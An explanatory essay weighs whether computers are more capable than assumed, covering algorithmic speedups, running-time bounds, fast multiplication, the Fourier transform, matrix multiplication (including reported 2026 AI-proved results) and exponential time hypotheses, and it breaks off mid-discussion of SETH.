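# Are computers more capable than people assume? The evidence from algorithms, programming, hardware and forecasts

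## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

What a computer can do depends on its hardware, the algorithm it follows (the step-by-step method for a task) and the program that implements that algorithm. Hardware has improved rapidly for decades. Algorithms and programs have also improved, though less visibly, and some programmers, mathematicians and AI researchers think most people, including experts, underestimate what computation can achieve. Some of them take this as a reason to expect AI to keep growing more capable. Others answer that many problems are hard in a mathematically precise sense, and that faster chips and better code will not change that.

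A small example shows what the optimists have in mind. John Wentworth's *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a program that matched French words to English words by counting how often each pair appeared in matching sentences. For every possible pair of words, it searched the whole collection of sentences for both. With 30,000 words in each language there are 900 million pairs, and checking each against 100,000 sentence pairs takes 90 trillion steps. Wentworth reordered the loops so that the program goes through the sentences once and counts only the word pairs it finds there. With ten words on each side, a sentence pair contains 100 word pairs, so the total is about 10 million steps. The new version ran in under a second, while the old one would not have finished before his class assignment was due.

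Wentworth remembers the slow code as part of scikit-learn, a widely used library of machine-learning tools. The totals are his own step counts for round numbers, and the full speedup also required a table that stores only word pairs that occur. If each language has V words and each sentence has w, the slow version takes V² steps per sentence pair and the fast one takes w². The fast version therefore reduces the steps by a factor of (V/w)², which here is 3,000², or 9 million.

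Cases like this one support a claim with three parts: people underestimate computers, known techniques would get far more out of existing machines than current programs do, and gains of this kind will continue and make AI more capable. Each part needs its own evidence. Programmers may know that their code is slow and leave it that way because machine time costs less than their own, so a program can have plenty of room for improvement even though nobody has underestimated the computer. A large improvement may also be possible only once. Wentworth's sentences contain about 2 million words, and an exact count requires reading them all, so no further trick could cut his 10 million steps by much more than a factor of five. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) makes the general point that little room for improvement remains once someone has found a method whose number of steps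 grows only in proportion to the input. Finally, a faster program does the same task sooner, but it lets an AI system do something new only if computing power was the obstacle.

Wentworth argues mainly for the claim about code, and offers it without much confidence, as a hypothesis to keep in mind. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that theorems about hard problems put only loose limits on what an AI could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the boldest position. In a conversation with Richard Ngo in late 2021, he guessed that a superintelligence could probably run a mind equal to a human one on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought humans might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years of work. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) wrote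 that he knew of no written justification for these remarks. His own, milder estimate was a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough, given the right algorithm and a few years spent refining it.

On the other side, the novelist Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than the size of their inputs, so each gain in machine intelligence would lead to a smaller one. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, wrote in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. In 2025, according to his own company, Intellectual Ventures, he still thought human-level AI would take "three to five miracles". Jie Wang (2023), in *Artificial intelligence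 can't solve all problems, computer scientist says*, also bases his argument on hard problems, such as factoring a large number.

### Running time

The running time of a method is the number of basic steps it needs, such as adding two numbers or comparing two words, as a function of the input size n. The table gives three common running times for inputs of three sizes. "Log" means the logarithm to base 2, roughly the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1.

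| Input size n | n log n | n² | 2 to the power n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1 million | a number with 302 digits |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 million | 1 trillion | a number with 301,030 digits |

A machine that performs a billion steps per second finishes the 20 million steps in a fiftieth of a second and the trillion in about 17 minutes. It will never finish the last column, even for n = 1,000. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle an input a thousand times larger if the method takes n steps, and about 32 times larger if it takes n² steps. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster machine can handle only ten more items. These limits on what faster hardware can do trouble Naam and Myhrvold, and they also explain why a better method can help more than any plausible new chip.

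Input size means the length of the input, which for a number is how many digits it has, not its value. Wang gives the example of 688,826,081, a nine-digit number that equals 25,253 × 27,277. Anyone can find the smaller factor by trying divisors one after another, and about 26,000 trials are enough because that factor cannot exceed the square root. But the square root of a 600-digit number has 300 digits. Trial division therefore takes time exponential in the number of digits, the kind of growth shown in the table's last column.

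Theorists usually state running times in "big O" notation. A method runs in O(n²) if there are fixed numbers c and m such that it takes at most c·n² steps on every input of size m or more. The notation hides the constant factor c, which still affects how long real programs take. Suppose one method takes 100·n·log n steps and another takes 2·n². The first has the better big O running time, but the second takes fewer steps on inputs of 2 to about 440 items. A method that becomes faster only on inputs too large to ever occur is called a galactic algorithm. Wentworth includes the theoretically fastest ways of multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) among these.

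Most theorems about running time also describe the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, so a programmer who relies on them alone can choose the slower program. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, never needs more than about 19 million comparisons for a million items. Quicksort picks one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger, and repeats the process on each part. If it keeps picking the smallest item, it needs about 500 billion comparisons for a million items. On a list in random order it needs about 25 million, and it usually runs faster than merge sort because it moves data around more efficiently, as Gwern notes.

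### Bounds, proofs and hardware

An upper bound is a proof that some method solves a problem within a given number of steps. Researchers can establish one by producing a method and counting its steps, and they can keep lowering it for a very long time. Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) describes a new improvement in matrix multiplication, whose basic rules date from 1812, though the gains of recent decades have been fairly modest.

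A lower bound is a proof that no method of a stated kind can use fewer than a given number of steps. Proving one is much harder than showing that a particular method is fast, because the proof has to cover methods nobody has thought of. Sorting is one of the few cases where the whole argument fits in a few lines. A list of n different items can be arranged in n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, a number written n!. Each comparison of two items has two outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k orders. A method that sorts by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items that is about 18.5 million, and merge sort needs at most 3% more.

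The words "of a stated kind" matter because the lower bound covers only methods that learn the order by comparing items. A program can put a million people in order of age without comparing them, by dropping each person into one of about 120 bins and then reading the bins in turn. The lower bound is still true, but it does not apply to this method.

Many limits on computers that people take as proved are well-tested beliefs. Often theorists have only a conditional lower bound, which they have proved on the assumption that some unproved hypothesis is true. The most famous such hypothesis is P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Theorists have proved that a polynomial-time method for the travelling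 salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, would give one for every problem in NP. Such a method therefore exists if and only if P = NP. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but nobody has proved that factoring is difficult, even assuming that P ≠ NP.

Proofs can contain mistakes, so mathematicians increasingly write them in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program check every step. This removes doubt about the reasoning, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

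A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, multiplication or similar operation on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with a limited number of digits. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the textbook way takes about 2 billion of them. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. Moore's law is the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, expect future gains to come increasingly from software, algorithms and better-organised chips. Wentworth's factor of 9 million equals about 23 doublings, or 46 years of Moore's law. An equal gain in speed would, if anything, take longer, because doubling the transistors doesn't necessarily double the speed. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) points out that a chip with many processing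 cores helps only with the part of a job that programmers can divide among them.

### Four things that are easily confused

Arguments about computers often confuse what is possible in principle with what the best known method does, what ordinary code does, and what people believe. The word-counting program shows how these differ. An exact count needs at least about 2 million steps, one for each word read. The better method takes 10 million steps, and the code in the library took 90 trillion. The people who used that library presumably believed it was about as fast as the job allowed, or never thought about it.

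From here on, headroom means the gap between what a machine does with the code in use and what it could do with the best known method. In this example, it is a factor of 9 million. The gap between the best known method and what is possible in principle is separate, and for most problems its size is unknown because the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

Some apparent disagreements disappear once we ask which of the four each person has in mind. Yudkowsky's remark about the 1995 home computer is about what is possible in principle, or after centuries of effort, while Wentworth's stories are about ordinary code. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* disputes that much headroom exists, because programmers soon used up what each new generation of graphics hardware allowed. It argues that no engineer, however clever, is likely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari 2600, a console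 from 1977. This is compatible with Wentworth's experience, because game programmers compete on speed and people who write general-purpose libraries mostly do not, so games should have far less slack.

Claims about impossibility need the same care. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* cites two kinds of theorem to show that computers cannot solve some tasks "in principle" or "in practice". The first is the undecidability of first-order logic, which means that no program can determine, for every statement in that logic, whether it is valid. Better hardware cannot remove this limit. The second is the NP-completeness of propositional satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. This theorem implies that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem for every formula, but the formulas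 people need to solve in practice may still be within reach.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem settles a question permanently, given its assumptions. An upper bound proves that a method exists, though the method may be galactic, meaning that it is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. A lower bound rules out only methods of the kind it covers. A timed experiment that compares two programs on the same machine includes the constant factors that theorems leave out. It shows how much headroom one program had, but not how common such headroom is, because people seldom write up failed attempts to speed up their code.

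A historical record can correct for a focus on successes if it covers a whole class of problems, including those that saw no progress. The correction may be large. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* cites a study in which nearly half of the algorithms never improved and only 14% improved faster than Moore's law. Historical records also show rates of improvement, which single experiments do not, but a past rate continues only if whatever produced it persists.

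AI measurements track how much computing it takes to train a system to a fixed result. Wentworth cites a 2020 OpenAI finding that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, by then took 44 times less computing. Such figures bear most directly on the claim about AI's future, but they show that an old result needs less computing, and a further argument is needed to conclude that AI will gain new abilities.

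Forecasts are evidence of what people believe. Once the outcome is known, we can tell whether people guessed too low or too high. Until then, forecasts mostly show how much informed people disagree. For example, Byrnes thought 10¹⁴ FLOP per second was more than enough to run a human-level AI. The median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3,000 times higher, even though it was for what Byrnes considered an easier standard of "human-level".

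A physical limit holds for every program on a given machine, including programs that nobody has written yet. Byrnes reports an objection based on such a limit to Yudkowsky's claim about the 286. To follow live video, a program must perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and the chip is too slow to do even that. He adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he doubts can hold enough knowledge for a human-like mind. The chip's limits are firm, but the task's requirements are less certain, since a program that looked at one pixel in a hundred might see well enough.

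## Theorems about multiplication, Fourier transforms and matrices

Nearly everyone learns to multiply at school, so multiplication is a good test of whether people underestimate what a better method can do. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take n² single-digit multiplications, plus some adding. Around 1956 Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, conjectured that with any method the work must grow at least in proportion to n². David Harvey, who later set a record for fast multiplication, explains in The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers* that Kolmogorov thought someone would surely have found a shortcut if there was one, because people had been multiplying for thousands of years.

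According to Communications of the ACM, Kolmogorov challenged a seminar audience at Moscow State University in 1960 to prove the conjecture. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, tried to prove it but found a faster method instead. It took him less than a week, according to Yeni Akit's *İlkokul matematiğini altüst eden 23 yaşındaki dahi! Bir haftada koca gizemi çözdü!*. Kolmogorov wrote up the result and published it with Karatsuba as first author. Karatsuba learned of the paper only when printed copies arrived by post.

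### Karatsuba's three multiplications

If 12 is written as 10a + b, with a = 1 and b = 2, and 34 as 10c + d, with c = 3 and d = 4, their product is 100·ac + 10·(ad + bc) + bd. The school method works out all four small products: ac = 3, ad = 4, bc = 6 and bd = 8. Karatsuba noticed that the answer needs only the sum ad + bc. Since (a + b) × (c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd, subtracting ac and bd from this one product gives that sum. Here 3 × 7 = 21, and 21 − 3 − 8 = 10. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408, from three multiplications instead of four.

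The method isn't worth using for two-digit numbers, but a, b, c and d can have more than one digit. If you split two 1,024-digit numbers into 512-digit halves, the same formula gives their product from three multiplications of 512-digit numbers. (The sums a + b and c + d may have one digit more, which doesn't change how the work grows.) Each of those multiplications takes three multiplications of 256-digit numbers, and so on. After ten halvings only single digits remain, and the method has used 3¹⁰ = 59,049 multiplications. The school method uses 1,024² = 1,048,576, nearly 18 times as many.

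In general there are log n halvings, so the count is 3 to the power log n, which equals n to the power log 3, or about n^1.585. With four products at each halving, the count would be 4 to the power log n, which is n² again. Doubling the number of digits triples the work in Karatsuba's method and quadruples it in the school method.

The total time for the additions also grows as n^1.585. Adding two numbers takes time proportional to their length, and each round of halving has three times as many pieces, each half as long, so its additions take 1.5 times as long as those in the round before. The last round therefore dominates the total. The additions do raise the constant factor, so the school method is faster for short numbers. Yeni Akit reports that Python switches to Karatsuba's method at about 630 digits.

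### The fast Fourier transform

Faster methods exist for longer numbers, and they start by turning each number into a polynomial. Communications of the ACM uses the example 635 × 258. The digits become the coefficients of 6x² + 3x + 5 and 2x² + 5x + 8, whose product is 12x⁴ + 36x³ + 73x² + 49x + 40. Setting x = 10 gives 163,830, the right answer.

Multiplying the polynomials term by term takes nine multiplications, as many as the school method. But the highest power in the product is x⁴, so five values determine it. One can therefore evaluate both polynomials at five points, multiply the values in pairs, and work out the product's coefficients from the five results. This takes five multiplications, plus the work of evaluating the polynomials and recovering the coefficients. Done naively, those two jobs take about n² steps each, which cancels the saving.

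The fast Fourier transform evaluates a polynomial quickly by choosing the points well. For example, 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ can be split into even and odd powers as (1 + 3x²) + x·(2 + 4x²). The brackets depend only on x², and x and −x have the same square, so one evaluation of the brackets serves two points. The four points 1, −1, i and −i, where i is the square root of −1, have only two squares, 1 and −1. The brackets equal 4 and 6 when x² = 1, and −2 and −2 when x² = −1. The polynomial is therefore 4 + 6 = 10 at 1, 4 − 6 = −2 at −1, −2 − 2i at i, and −2 + 2i at −i.

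With more coefficients, each bracket is itself a polynomial half as long, and the same trick applies to it if the squares of the points also come in pairs of opposite sign. The n complex numbers whose nth power is 1 have this property at every halving if n is a power of 2. Each round of halving takes n weighted additions and there are log n rounds, so the calculation takes n log n steps. Running nearly the same calculation on the values gives back the coefficients.

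The list of values is the discrete Fourier transform of the list of coefficients. The same arithmetic, applied to samples of a sound, gives the strength of each frequency in it, so the method is useful far beyond multiplication. James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) lists MRI scanners, audio codecs and mobile phones among the things that use it.

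In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the transform to multiply n-digit numbers in about n × log n × log log n steps. The log log n factor arises because the transform itself involves multiplying shorter numbers, which their method does by applying itself again, for about log log n rounds. They suspected that the fewest steps possible was about n × log n. Martin Fürer reduced the extra factor in 2007, and Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven removed it in 2019. Van der Hoeven told Communications of the ACM that he would be very surprised if anyone did better.

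### Below n log n

On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its internal models. Two of them went below n log n, one for integer multiplication and the other for the Fourier transform. A commentator quoted on the blog thezvi thought the multiplication result was perhaps the most shocking in the release, because very few people would have predicted that anyone could break that barrier even slightly.

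Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, gives the transform's new running time as n × (log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 10⁻¹³, and judges the improvement to have "absolutely no practical value, for now". For a million samples, it saves about six millionths of a single step out of 21 million. To halve the number of steps, log n would have to reach 2 to the power 10 trillion. In November, Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, built on constructions by Sussman and Kartal to prove in Lean that the exponent of log n can be 0.00302 below 1. That reduction is 30 billion times OpenAI's ε, but it still saves less than 1% of the steps for a million samples.

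None of this established how far the running time could fall. To find that limit, theorists have to define which methods are allowed, and for the Fourier transform they usually allow linear circuits. Each gate in a linear circuit takes two available values, multiplies each by a constant, and adds the results. Running time is measured by the number of gates. The fast Fourier transform is a linear circuit with n log n gates.

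Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that ½·n log n gates are necessary if no constant is larger than 1 in absolute value. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) sketches his argument. Each value in the circuit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the weights form a table. Any square piece of this table has a determinant, a number that measures how much the piece stretches volumes. The largest determinant starts at 1, and each gate can at most double it. The table of the complete transform has determinant n^(n/2), so the circuit needs at least log(n^(n/2)) = ½·n log n gates. The argument fails if constants may be large, since one gate could then raise the determinant by any amount. It also fails if every output is divided by √n, a common convention, because the determinant is then 1.

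OpenAI removed the restriction on constants on 24 November 2026, proving that every linear circuit for the transform needs at least a constant times n × √(log n) gates. It also proved that, for any ε above zero, n × (log n)^(½+ε) gates are enough up to a constant factor. The right power of log n is therefore one half, although Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that nobody has yet removed the ε from the upper bound. Theorists had been trying since the 1970s to show that some specific calculation of this kind needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates.

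The proof of the lower bound splits the table of weights of any circuit with too few gates into two parts. Short paths through the circuit give a part in which most entries are zero, and long paths give a part built from few independent combinations of the inputs. The transform's table cannot be split this way, so no such circuit can compute it. For the upper bound, the circuit processes many inputs together, uses a polynomial to predict almost every output with little computation, and then corrects the few wrong ones.

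Both bounds have Lean proofs. Maier reports that a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the proofs in about four hours, and that a deliberately altered statement, with one third in place of one half, failed the check as it should.

The table compares running times at n = 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and omits constant factors. For multiplication, n is the number of digits, and for the Fourier transform, it is the number of samples.

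| Method | Problem | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | both | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| Karatsuba, 1960 | multiplication | n^1.585 | 3.5 billion |
| Schönhage and Strassen, 1971 | multiplication | n log n log log n | 91 million |
| Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | transform | n log n | 21 million |
| Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2019 | multiplication | n log n | 21 million |
| Yao and Liu, November 2026 | transform | n (log n)^0.997 | 20.8 million |
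| OpenAI, November 2026 | transform | n √(log n) | 4.7 million |

Nearly all of the gain came early, with the fast Fourier transform, which reduces the count by a factor of about 52,000 compared with direct calculation. The theorem of November 2026 leaves only a further factor of 4.5 to gain at this size, and even that is out of reach at present. Maier points out that OpenAI gives no constants for its upper bound, and that the model doesn't count moving data or fetching it from memory, which take most of the time in real implementations.

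The new lower bound applies only to the Fourier transform. An algorithm for multiplying whole numbers works on digits and doesn't have to compute a Fourier transform, so the theorem leaves open how much faster multiplication can get.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns combines each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The product has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the method uses n³ multiplications, or eight for 2 × 2 matrices.

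According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Strassen tried in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2×2 matrices requires eight multiplications, and after some time without a proof he realised that seven were enough. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second rows (e, f) and (g, h). The table shows his seven products when a to h are the numbers 1 to 8.

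| Product | Formula | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 | 65 |
| P2 | (c + d)e | 7 × 5 | 35 |
| P3 | a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| P4 | d(g − e) | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| P5 | (a + b)h | 3 × 8 | 24 |
| P6 | (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 | 22 |
| P7 | (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 | −30 |

The top row of the answer is P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 = 19 and P3 + P5 = 22. The bottom row is P2 + P4 = 43 and P1 − P2 + P3 + P6 = 50. The textbook method gives the same four numbers.

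As with Karatsuba's trick, the letters don't have to be single numbers. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, a to h stand for matrices half the size. The formulas still hold because they never swap the order of two factors, which can change the product of two matrices. Using the same seven formulas to multiply the blocks, and then their blocks, takes 7^(log₂ n), or about n^2.807, multiplications of single numbers. The additions only raise the constant factor, for the same reason as before.

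Strassen's reasoning works for any small case. If a formula multiplies v × v matrices with r multiplications, repeating it on blocks gives a running time with exponent log r / log v. Strassen's formulas have v = 2 and r = 7, so the exponent is 2.807. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for algorithms, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's formulas need when applied twice. This lowers the exponent to 2.792. Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that any such method can approach.

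### From 2.807 to exactly 9/4

The product has n² entries, and a program has to write them all down, so ω cannot be below 2. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Successive records moved towards that value through increasingly elaborate formulas, but the computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine that the gains after 1987 were "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". By 2025 the best exponent was 2.371339, and by August 2026 it was 2.371177. For matrices with 4,096 rows, that last improvement reduces n^ω by about 0.1%.

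In late September 2026 OpenAI brought the matrix multiplication exponent below 2.258, and a preprint dated 2 October brought it to 9/4, or 2.25. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the improvement to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a metre. Theorists had already proved that broad generalisations of the older approach could not get below about 2.308. The new proof got past that barrier by starting from the fact that polynomials can be multiplied quickly.

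*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains how. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients takes only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications instead of *a* × *b*, using the evaluation trick that saved multiplications in 635 × 258. If *a* = 1, this means multiplying a row of *b* numbers by a single number, which is also the simplest kind of matrix multiplication. So the proof computes large polynomial products with few multiplications and breaks them down into many tiny matrix products. One step gets three smaller polynomial products out of a single longer one, using its lowest coefficients for the first, its highest for the second and some in between for the third. The tiny matrix products then combine into large square ones. Some of the formulas are exact only in the limit as a variable shrinks to zero, but Strassen's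 theory allows for that without changing the exponent.

OpenAI proved this for matrices of complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, extended it to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For some oblong shapes the method is about as fast as any method can be. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes hardly more than n⁴ steps, and any method needs at least n⁴ because the answer has n⁴ entries. They also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can bring the exponent for square matrices below 9/4, though a different idea might.

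On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is 9/4 over every field. The result covers formal arithmetic circuits, which treat the matrix entries as unknowns, may add, subtract, multiply and divide, and must produce every entry of the answer exactly (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Earlier lower bounds had reached only about 2.5 × n² multiplications, which did not rule out an exponent of 2. According to Kasanmascheff, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any exponent above 2 than by the value 9/4.

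The proof is by contradiction and runs through a seemingly unrelated problem, checking whether the items in a list are all different. A method with an exponent below 9/4 would let one merge many networks that do this check into a single smaller network, again and again, until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows. (That theorem's companion result for ordinary logic circuits is what theorists had sought since the early 1970s, as Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports.)

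The manuscript also gives a lower bound for each matrix size n. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, even if additions are not counted. The bound comes from using Strassen's rule in reverse. If 22 multiplications were enough for 4 × 4 matrices, the exponent would be log 22 / log 4 = 2.23, which is impossible because it is below 9/4, so a formula of Strassen's kind needs at least 23. More general circuits can need as few as half as many, so the bound includes the factor ½ and is 12 for this size.

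The Lean proof covers the exponent but not the lower bound for each matrix size. Maier read the formal statement and found that its circuits only add, subtract and multiply, whereas Kasanmascheff writes that the formal result also holds with division. The disagreement matters little for ω, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed over infinite fields without changing the exponent. The theorem also rules out the result of a September preprint, in which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun derived an exponent of 2 over every field.

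For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the exponents give these counts:

| Exponent | Status | 4,096 to that power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | textbook method | 68.7 billion |
| 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | 13.8 billion |
| 2.371177 | record in August 2026 | 368 million |
| 2.25 | proved optimal, November 2026 | 134 million |
| 2 | what many researchers expected | 16.8 million |

The figures for the textbook method and Strassen's method are exact numbers of multiplications. The others leave out constant factors so large that the methods are impractical.

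Kolmogorov, van der Hoeven and nearly everyone else who worked on multiplication underestimated what algorithms could do, while the researchers who expected matrix multiplication to have exponent 2 overestimated it.

### Which of these methods people can use

Karatsuba's method is in everyday use. Harvey thinks it very likely that any device opening an encrypted web page uses it, since encryption multiplies numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits. For numbers beyond a few hundred thousand digits, the GNU Multiple Precision Arithmetic Library, on which standard mathematical software depends, switches to a streamlined version of Schönhage and Strassen's method. The fast Fourier transform saves work even on small inputs, needing 24 gates for eight samples compared with 56 for the direct calculation.

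The n log n multiplication method of 2019 is a galactic algorithm, meaning that it is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Harvey and van der Hoeven's proof applies only to numbers with more than 2^(1729¹²) binary digits. The observable universe contains about 2²⁷⁰ particles, so nobody could write such a number down. They did not try to lower the threshold, and other researchers will probably manage to, but it would have to fall very far before the method was useful. OpenAI's October methods for multiplication and the transform improve on n log n by so little that they are even further from practical use.

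Strassen's method for multiplying matrices has a less clear advantage once every operation is counted. One round saves one of the eight block multiplications in the textbook method but uses 18 block additions instead of four. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ − n² operations with the textbook method and 1.75n³ + 2.75n² with a single round of Strassen's, which is fewer once n exceeds 15. For 4,096 rows, the textbook method takes 137 billion operations. Strassen's method takes 97 billion if it is carried all the way down to single numbers, and 83 billion of those are additions. It takes 64 billion if it stops at blocks of 64 rows and multiplies those in the textbook way. Counting every operation therefore reduces the fivefold saving in the table to a little over twofold. The saving is smaller still on real machines, because programmers have tuned the textbook method to the way processors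 fetch data, and the break-even point in practice is far above 16 rows.

The later records have no known break-even point. A formula for v × v blocks does not help with a matrix that has fewer than v rows, and the record exponents come from combining formulas into larger and larger ones. Theorists analyse these methods but do not run them. OpenAI's October proof of 9/4 did not construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) does give an explicit algorithm that uses only integer arithmetic, but it also approaches 9/4 through a fixed formula on very many blocks.

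Strassen's formula and the fast Fourier transform are practical because they halve the problem with only a handful of additions, which keeps their constant factors small. They provide most of the speedup available at practical sizes. Later methods lowered the exponent or the power of log n, but their constants grew much faster than the savings. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in modern AI, so a usable method with an exponent near 9/4 would be very valuable, but the theorems do not provide one.

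The matching lower bound shows that no exact method of this kind can have an exponent below 2.25, whether people or AI design it. In 2025, when the record had fallen from 2.81 to 2.37, it was reasonable to expect it to keep falling towards 2. The theorem doesn't cover programs that accept approximate answers or exploit matrices with many zeros, much as the lower bound for sorting by comparison doesn't cover sorting by age into bins. It also doesn't settle the constant factor. At 4,096 rows, OpenAI's lower bound is 67 million multiplications, while Strassen's method uses 13.8 billion, about 206 times as many, and nobody knows how much of that gap a practical algorithm could close.

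## Theorems about search, optimisation and the limits of computation

Every method for multiplying numbers or matrices finishes in a reasonable time, and mathematicians disagreed only about how much faster the methods could get. For many other problems, all known methods search through a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the size of the input, and people have believed that no possible method can avoid most of this search.

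The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their opposites with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here is an input with three variables and three clauses:

- x or y or z
- (not x) or (not y) or z
- x or (not y) or (not z)

The first clause fails only if all three variables are false. The second fails only if x and y are true and z is false, and the third only if x is false and y and z are true. Each clause excludes a different one of the eight possible assignments, so five remain and the answer is yes.

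A 3-SAT input with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The best methods with a proved running time take about 1.308ⁿ steps, or roughly 500 billion for 100 variables, but that is still exponential growth. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego conjectured that the growth would always be exponential. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that there is a fixed number c above 1 such that no method solves every 3-SAT input in cⁿ steps.

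The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is a stronger version of ETH that deals with longer clauses. Ryan Williams's slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from about 2014, give the best known running time for clauses of up to k entries as about 2^(n − n/k), so the advantage over trying every assignment shrinks as k grows. SETH holds that this is unavoidable, meaning that for every c below 2, there is some clause length for which no method takes only cⁿ steps. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would refute both.

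### How a hypothesis becomes a lower bound

Theorists wanted these hypotheses because P ≠ NP is too imprecise for many questions about running time. It implies that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time method, but leaves open whether the best method takes 2ⁿ steps or only 2 to the power √n. It also doesn't help with problems that already have polynomial-time methods, such as whether a method that takes n² steps can be improved to n^1.5. Theorists can use ETH and SETH, which are more precise, to answer such questions. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic counts more than 800 published papers that rest on ETH.

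The papers translate one problem into another, and Williams's slides give a short example. It starts with a formula that has N variables and clauses of any length, and splits the variables into two halves, each with 2^(N/2) possible assignments. Each half-assignment becomes a row with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment already makes that clause true and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both rows.

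For 40 variables this gives two lists of about a million rows. Comparing every row in one list with every row in the other takes about a trillion steps, the same as trying all 2⁴⁰ assignments. If an algorithm could search two lists of m rows in m^1.9 steps instead of m², then solving the formula would take about 2^(0.95N) steps for any clause length, since m is 2^(N/2), and SETH would be false. So if SETH is true, searching the lists must take about m² steps.

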